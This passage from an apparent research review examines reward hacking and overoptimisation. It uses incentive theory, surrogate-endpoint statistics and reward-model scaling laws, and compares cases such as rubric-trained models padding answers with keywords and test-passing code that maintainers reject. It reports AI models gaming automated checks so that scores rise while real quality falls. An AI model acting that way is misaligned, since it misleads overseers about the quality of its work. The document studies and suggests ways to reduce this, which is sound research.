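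Such a judge might still give the list too much weight. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel could recognise the longer, less accurate answers as worse, yet preferred them when judging by the rubric. Their training used the weighted sum, so it is unclear whether whole-answer ratings with a rubric would stay more reliable over a long training run.

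## Why some gains carry over and others do not

Training on rubrics raised models' scores while making their answers worse, but training on mathematics made some base models better at conversation. Both kinds of result are familiar outside AI. Economists have studied what happens when an employer pays for only part of a job, and medical statisticians have studied when a quick measurement can replace the outcome that matters. Their work, along with some AI theory, helps explain which gains carry over to overall quality.

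### Tasks that compete and tasks that help each other

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests don't measure. In the paper's model, the effect on these untested skills depends on whether more work on the tested skills makes teaching the untested ones harder or easier.

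A small version has two tasks. A worker puts effort t₁ into a checked task and t₂ into an unchecked one. Each unit of effort gives the worker satisfaction worth 6, and each unit on the checked task also earns a reward *a*. The worker's net benefit is

(6 + a)t₁ + 6t₂ − ½t₁² − ½t₂² − c·t₁t₂

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort cost more than the last. If *c* is positive, work on one task makes the other more tiring, so the tasks compete. If *c* is negative, work on one makes the other easier. At the worker's best choice, a little more effort on either task brings no net benefit, so

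t₁ + c·t₂ = 6 + a

t₂ + c·t₁ = 6

Solving these equations gives

t₁ = (6 + a − 6c) / (1 − c²)

t₂ = (6 − c(6 + a)) / (1 − c²)

| How the tasks interact | c | t₁ and t₂ with no reward | t₁ and t₂ with a reward of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.5 | 4 and 4 | 8 and 2 |
| They don't interact | 0 | 6 and 6 | 9 and 6 |
| They help each other | −0.5 | 12 and 12 | 16 and 14 |

The reward always increases effort on the checked task. Effort on the unchecked task halves when the tasks compete and rises when they help each other.

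The effect on overall quality also depends on how the parts combine. When the tasks compete, overall quality rises from 8 to 10 if it is the sum of the two efforts, stays at 16 if it is their product, and falls from 4 to 2 if it equals the smaller effort. With a reward of 6, the worker puts 12 units into the checked task and none into the other, so the product is zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a result of this kind for home repairs. A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not how courteous or careful the contractor is. If finishing on time takes limited attention away from courtesy and care, and the job is worth nothing without them, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality.

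In less extreme cases some reward is worthwhile. Suppose the employer measures the checked task exactly, and an extra unit of effort is worth B₁ on the checked task and B₂ on the unchecked one. In the two-task version, the best reward is

a = B₁ − c·B₂

If B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 2, the best reward is 0 when the tasks compete, 1 when they don't interact, and 2 when they help each other.

A language model is limited by its size, the length of its answer and how far it can move from its starting version, rather than by fatigue. The requirements for word counts and keywords competed with the actual task when Pyatkin and colleagues' model filled its answer with bold keywords and never solved the flower shop's problem. The KL penalty, which limits how far the model moves from its starting version, has roughly the same effect as the worker's satisfaction, because it pulls the model towards the unchecked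 work.

Because *c* is the same in both equations, the model predicts that if rewarding the checked task harms the unchecked one, rewarding the unchecked task should harm the checked one. Hong and colleagues saw this while training the small Janus-Pro image generator. A detector reward lowered preference and aesthetic scores, while a reward from the preference model HPS lowered scores for showing the right objects. Benefits were also mutual in Yin and colleagues' experiments on a base language model, where mathematics training improved conversation and chat training improved mathematics.

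The evidence is not entirely consistent, since either reward improved all three of the small Janus-Pro model's ratings on the WISE benchmark.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. A developer could similarly train one model to write code that passes tests and another to tidy that code, then rerun the tests on the result.

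### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when an AI system optimises an objective that omits something people value. Contract law and economics deal with a similar problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers with people who write contracts, since both struggle to put what they want into explicit terms.

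Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. People value four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four amounts, but users' attention is limited, so the squares of the amounts can't add up to more than 100. The website optimises only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each.

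| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score the website optimises | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the score and the total value rise together, because the website had put very little into revenue and engagement. Once all four numbers reach 5, the score keeps rising but the total value falls.

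Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such a loss can exceed any given amount under these assumptions:

- People value every attribute, and more of each is always better.
- The attributes draw on limited resources, so nobody can keep raising one without eventually lowering another.
- The objective rises with the attributes it includes, but omits at least one attribute and never changes.
- The system keeps optimising until the objective is as high as it can go, or rises without limit.
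- Pushing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns ensure this under some further technical conditions.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains.

In the example, the loss stops at a total of 14.1 because diversity and well-being can't go below zero.

These assumptions often don't hold in AI training, so an incomplete reward doesn't always cause harm. A weak model may have unused capacity, which lets its checked and unchecked abilities improve together. This may have happened with the small Janus-Pro model and with the base model that became better at conversation.

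A KL penalty breaks the fourth assumption by limiting how far the optimisation goes. Ideally, it would also keep the omitted qualities from changing. If they stayed fixed, and the objective weighted the included qualities as people do, every gain in the objective would be a gain in total value. A penalty on overall movement only approximates this, because it doesn't take into account which changes people would mind.

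Developers can also change the objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small steps increase total value if the system wastes nothing and the objective covers the attributes where extra resources currently do the most good. In the example, this works until all four numbers are 5. FrontierCode's added requirements and MetaRubric's revisions during training are practical attempts to keep an objective up to date.

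### When a score can replace a judgment

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked when a medical trial can measure something convenient, such as blood pressure, instead of the outcome that matters, such as heart disease. A correlation between the two is not enough. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac deaths. Later trials found the drug increased cardiac deaths.

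Prentice's main criterion is that once we know the surrogate (the convenient measurement), the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Prentice states this for the rate at which patients die or fall ill over time. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome. If the criterion holds, a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate can't change the outcome either.

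We can apply this to the two Flow-GRPO models that Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval's checks. The surrogate is whether a picture passes, the treatment is the KL penalty, and the outcome is picture quality. Both models scored 0.95. If quality depended only on whether a picture passed, each model's average quality would be

0.95 × average quality of passing pictures + 0.05 × average quality of failing pictures

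and the two averages would be equal. The quality model DeQA gave 4.01 to the model trained with the penalty and 2.77 to the one trained without it, so GenEval fails the test for this comparison.

The caveat is that models, not people, scored the quality, and on prompts other than GenEval's own.

METR's maintainer study is a similar test with human judges. Among changes that passed the tests, maintainers accepted 68% of those written by humans and roughly 39% of those written by AI. Whether a human or an AI wrote a change therefore still helps predict its acceptance, even when it has passed the tests.

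Prentice stresses that a surrogate measure is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, GenEval might be good enough for comparing models trained with similar penalties. Maintainers accepted about the same share of code that passed the tests from older and newer models, so tests may also be better for comparing generations of models than for comparing models with people.

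The medical guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) identifies a further difficulty for AI developers, who need to know whether a change in an automatic score predicts a change in what users do, across many possible updates. It proves that Prentice's criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

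Suppose an update lengthens a chatbot's answers in two products. Users like the extra detail in one product but find it annoying in the other. Length could explain the update's whole effect in both products, as Prentice requires, but measuring length in a third product wouldn't show whether its users benefit.

Developers therefore need a record of many past updates, showing how each one affected both the score and users. Measurement error can make a useful score look poor in such a record. In Schultzberg's numerical example, the true effects on the score explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on users. Measurement error in the two effects multiplies this figure by 0.8 and 0.5, so it appears to be only 24%. But in 183 experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, both effects were measured precisely and the relationship was still weak, so measurement error is not always the cause.

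A checker that is more accurate for one model than another can rank the worse model higher. Suppose a checker passes 80% of model A's correct pictures and 60% of model B's, and never passes a wrong one. If A gets 60% of its pictures right and B gets 75%, A scores 48% and B scores 45%. Bhatnagar found a difference in checker accuracy of roughly this size between pictures from a GenEval-trained model and correct pictures picked from the original model.

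### How far to optimise an imperfect score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as training pushes an imperfect score higher and higher. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a preference model with 6 billion parameters played the part of people. Gao and colleagues trained other, mostly much smaller preference models on its choices and then optimised language models against those, usually without a KL penalty. The large model's score for the answers rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the curve well:

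R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the large model's score, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting version. A larger α means a larger gain at a given *d*, and a larger β means further optimisation becomes harmful sooner.

The slope of the curve is

dR/dd = α − β log d − β

The peak is where the slope is zero, which gives log d = α/β − 1, or

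d = exp(α/β − 1)

Substituting this distance into the formula gives a peak gain of β times the distance. The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak.

As an invented example, take α = 1 and β = 0.5. The peak is at d = exp(1), or about 2.72.

| Distance d | Gain R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 0 |
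| 8 | −0.32 |

The model already has 74% of the maximum gain at a distance of 1, so stopping early gives up fairly little. At a distance of 6, it has lost more than half of the maximum gain.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger preference models had a lower β, while α hardly changed. Lowering β to 0.4 in the example moves the peak to 4.48 and raises the best gain to 1.79. A better checker therefore increases the gain and makes it safe to optimise further. More preference data also helped, once there were about 2,000 comparisons.

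Random error alone wouldn't explain the decline. Suppose the imperfect score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then half of any apparent gain is real, so true quality keeps rising with the score. For quality to fall, the relationship between score and quality has to change as the answers change. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better in the training data, a preference model may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it even when answers are too long.

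Retraining the preference model on fresh answers could delay the decline. If a developer covers a distance *d* in *k* equal stages with a new preference model each time, the formula gives an extra gain of

β·d·log k

In the example, one run to a distance of 6 gains 0.62, but three stages of distance 2 gain about 3.9 in total. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. They expect the result to fail if the stages are too short. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a similar strategy, repeatedly retraining its proof verifier.

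Later work supports the general shape more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate preference model. With GPT-4 as judge, Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic curve in *d* had a similar error. The formula also can't be right very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite.

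Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In a simplified model of the problem, they prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of quality among answers. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so moving further from the starting model is pointless without more data. More data helps slowly, however. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 24%.

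Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a preference model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. The best gain grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), as predicted, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest models. They picked or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model, so we don't yet know whether the result holds for training. None of these three studies used human judges.

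The studies also differ on whether a KL penalty works better than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that it gave no better result at a given KL distance, while Liu and colleagues found that it did more than early stopping for images. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend on the training settings. The results may also differ because Gao and colleagues' reward was meant to predict overall quality, whereas GenEval doesn't measure most aspects of quality, so the penalty has more of them to protect.

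### Conditions that favour transfer

Gains are more likely to transfer when the checked and unchecked parts depend on the same skill, which corresponds to a negative *c* in the two-task example. Right answers and sound reasoning seem to depend on the same skill in hard mathematics problems, but not in many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles.

Limiting optimisation also helps gains carry over. In both the over-optimisation curve and the website example, quality rises at first and later falls. The training reward keeps rising after quality has peaked, so deciding when to stop requires a separate measurement, ideally people's ratings of a sample of outputs.

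The checker should cover the failures that training is likely to cause, which is easier than covering everything people value. For example, Flow-GRPO training with a penalty hardly affected texture, so a texture check would have added little. But detector training often produced malformed objects, and adding ArtifactReward to catch them helped.

The last condition is a whole that needs every part, as long as the other parts are already good. Suppose people accept an output only if it passes the check and is also good in every unchecked respect. If a share *p* of outputs passes, and a share *q* of those is good in the other respects, then

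share accepted = p × q

If training raises the test pass rate *p* by 10 points and doesn't change *q*, the share of passing work that people accept, acceptance rises by 10*q* points. With METR's adjusted *q* of about 0.58 for AI code, a 10-point gain on the tests would raise acceptance by about 6 points. If *q* were zero, as in METR's small pilot, passing more tests would not raise acceptance.

Neglecting one part also does more harm when overall quality depends on the product of the parts. If training raises *p* from 50% to 70% but lowers *q* from 0.6 to 0.4, acceptance (*p* × *q*) falls from 30% to 28%.

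### The cases compared

| Case | What a program or judge model checked | Who judged the whole | Measure | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval audit, Kamath and colleagues | Objects, counts, colours and positions | People, but only for match with the prompt | Level gap and trend gap | Checker 17.7 points too low for the newest model, and human scores rose 20 points more | Most errors reject good pictures once nearly all are good, and the detector is out of date |
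| Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, Liu and colleagues | GenEval's checks | Models | Training effect | Quality fell | Nothing protected the omitted qualities |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty, Liu and colleagues | GenEval's checks | Models | Training effect | Quality stayed about the same | The penalty limited the optimisation |
| Words in pictures, Mao and colleagues | Correct text | 12 people | Training effect | Aesthetics and image quality fell | The reward covered only the text, apparently with no KL penalty |
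| Open-source code, METR | Hidden tests | Maintainers | Level gap and trend gap | Test scores 24.2 points too high, trend unclear | Tests miss code quality and some faults in function |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Hidden tests | Nobody, though engineers reviewed the tasks | None of the three | Most of the rise is probably real | Copied solutions explain only part of it |
| Competition problems, Dekoninck and colleagues | Final answers | Expert judges, for validity | Level gap | Requiring a valid proof cut accuracy by about 8% for one model and almost 30% for another | Flawed arguments can reach right answers |
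| Proof style, Petrov and colleagues | Answers and completeness | Models, with a small human test | Rough trend across successive models | Mixed | Many styles of proof can be correct |
| Mathematics and conversation, Yin and colleagues | Final answers | A language model | Training effect | Large gain for a base model, small gain for one that could already converse | Shared basic skills and room to improve |
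| Precise instructions, Pyatkin and colleagues | Keywords, word counts and similar constraints | A language model | Training effect | Judged quality fell from 33.5 to 21.3 | Constraints competed with the content of the answer |
| Medical rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues | Listed criteria | Three language models | Training effect | Overall quality fell by about 1 point on a seven-point scale | The lists rewarded added content and missed false claims and padding |

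Only Mao and colleagues' study combines a training effect with people's ratings of quality.
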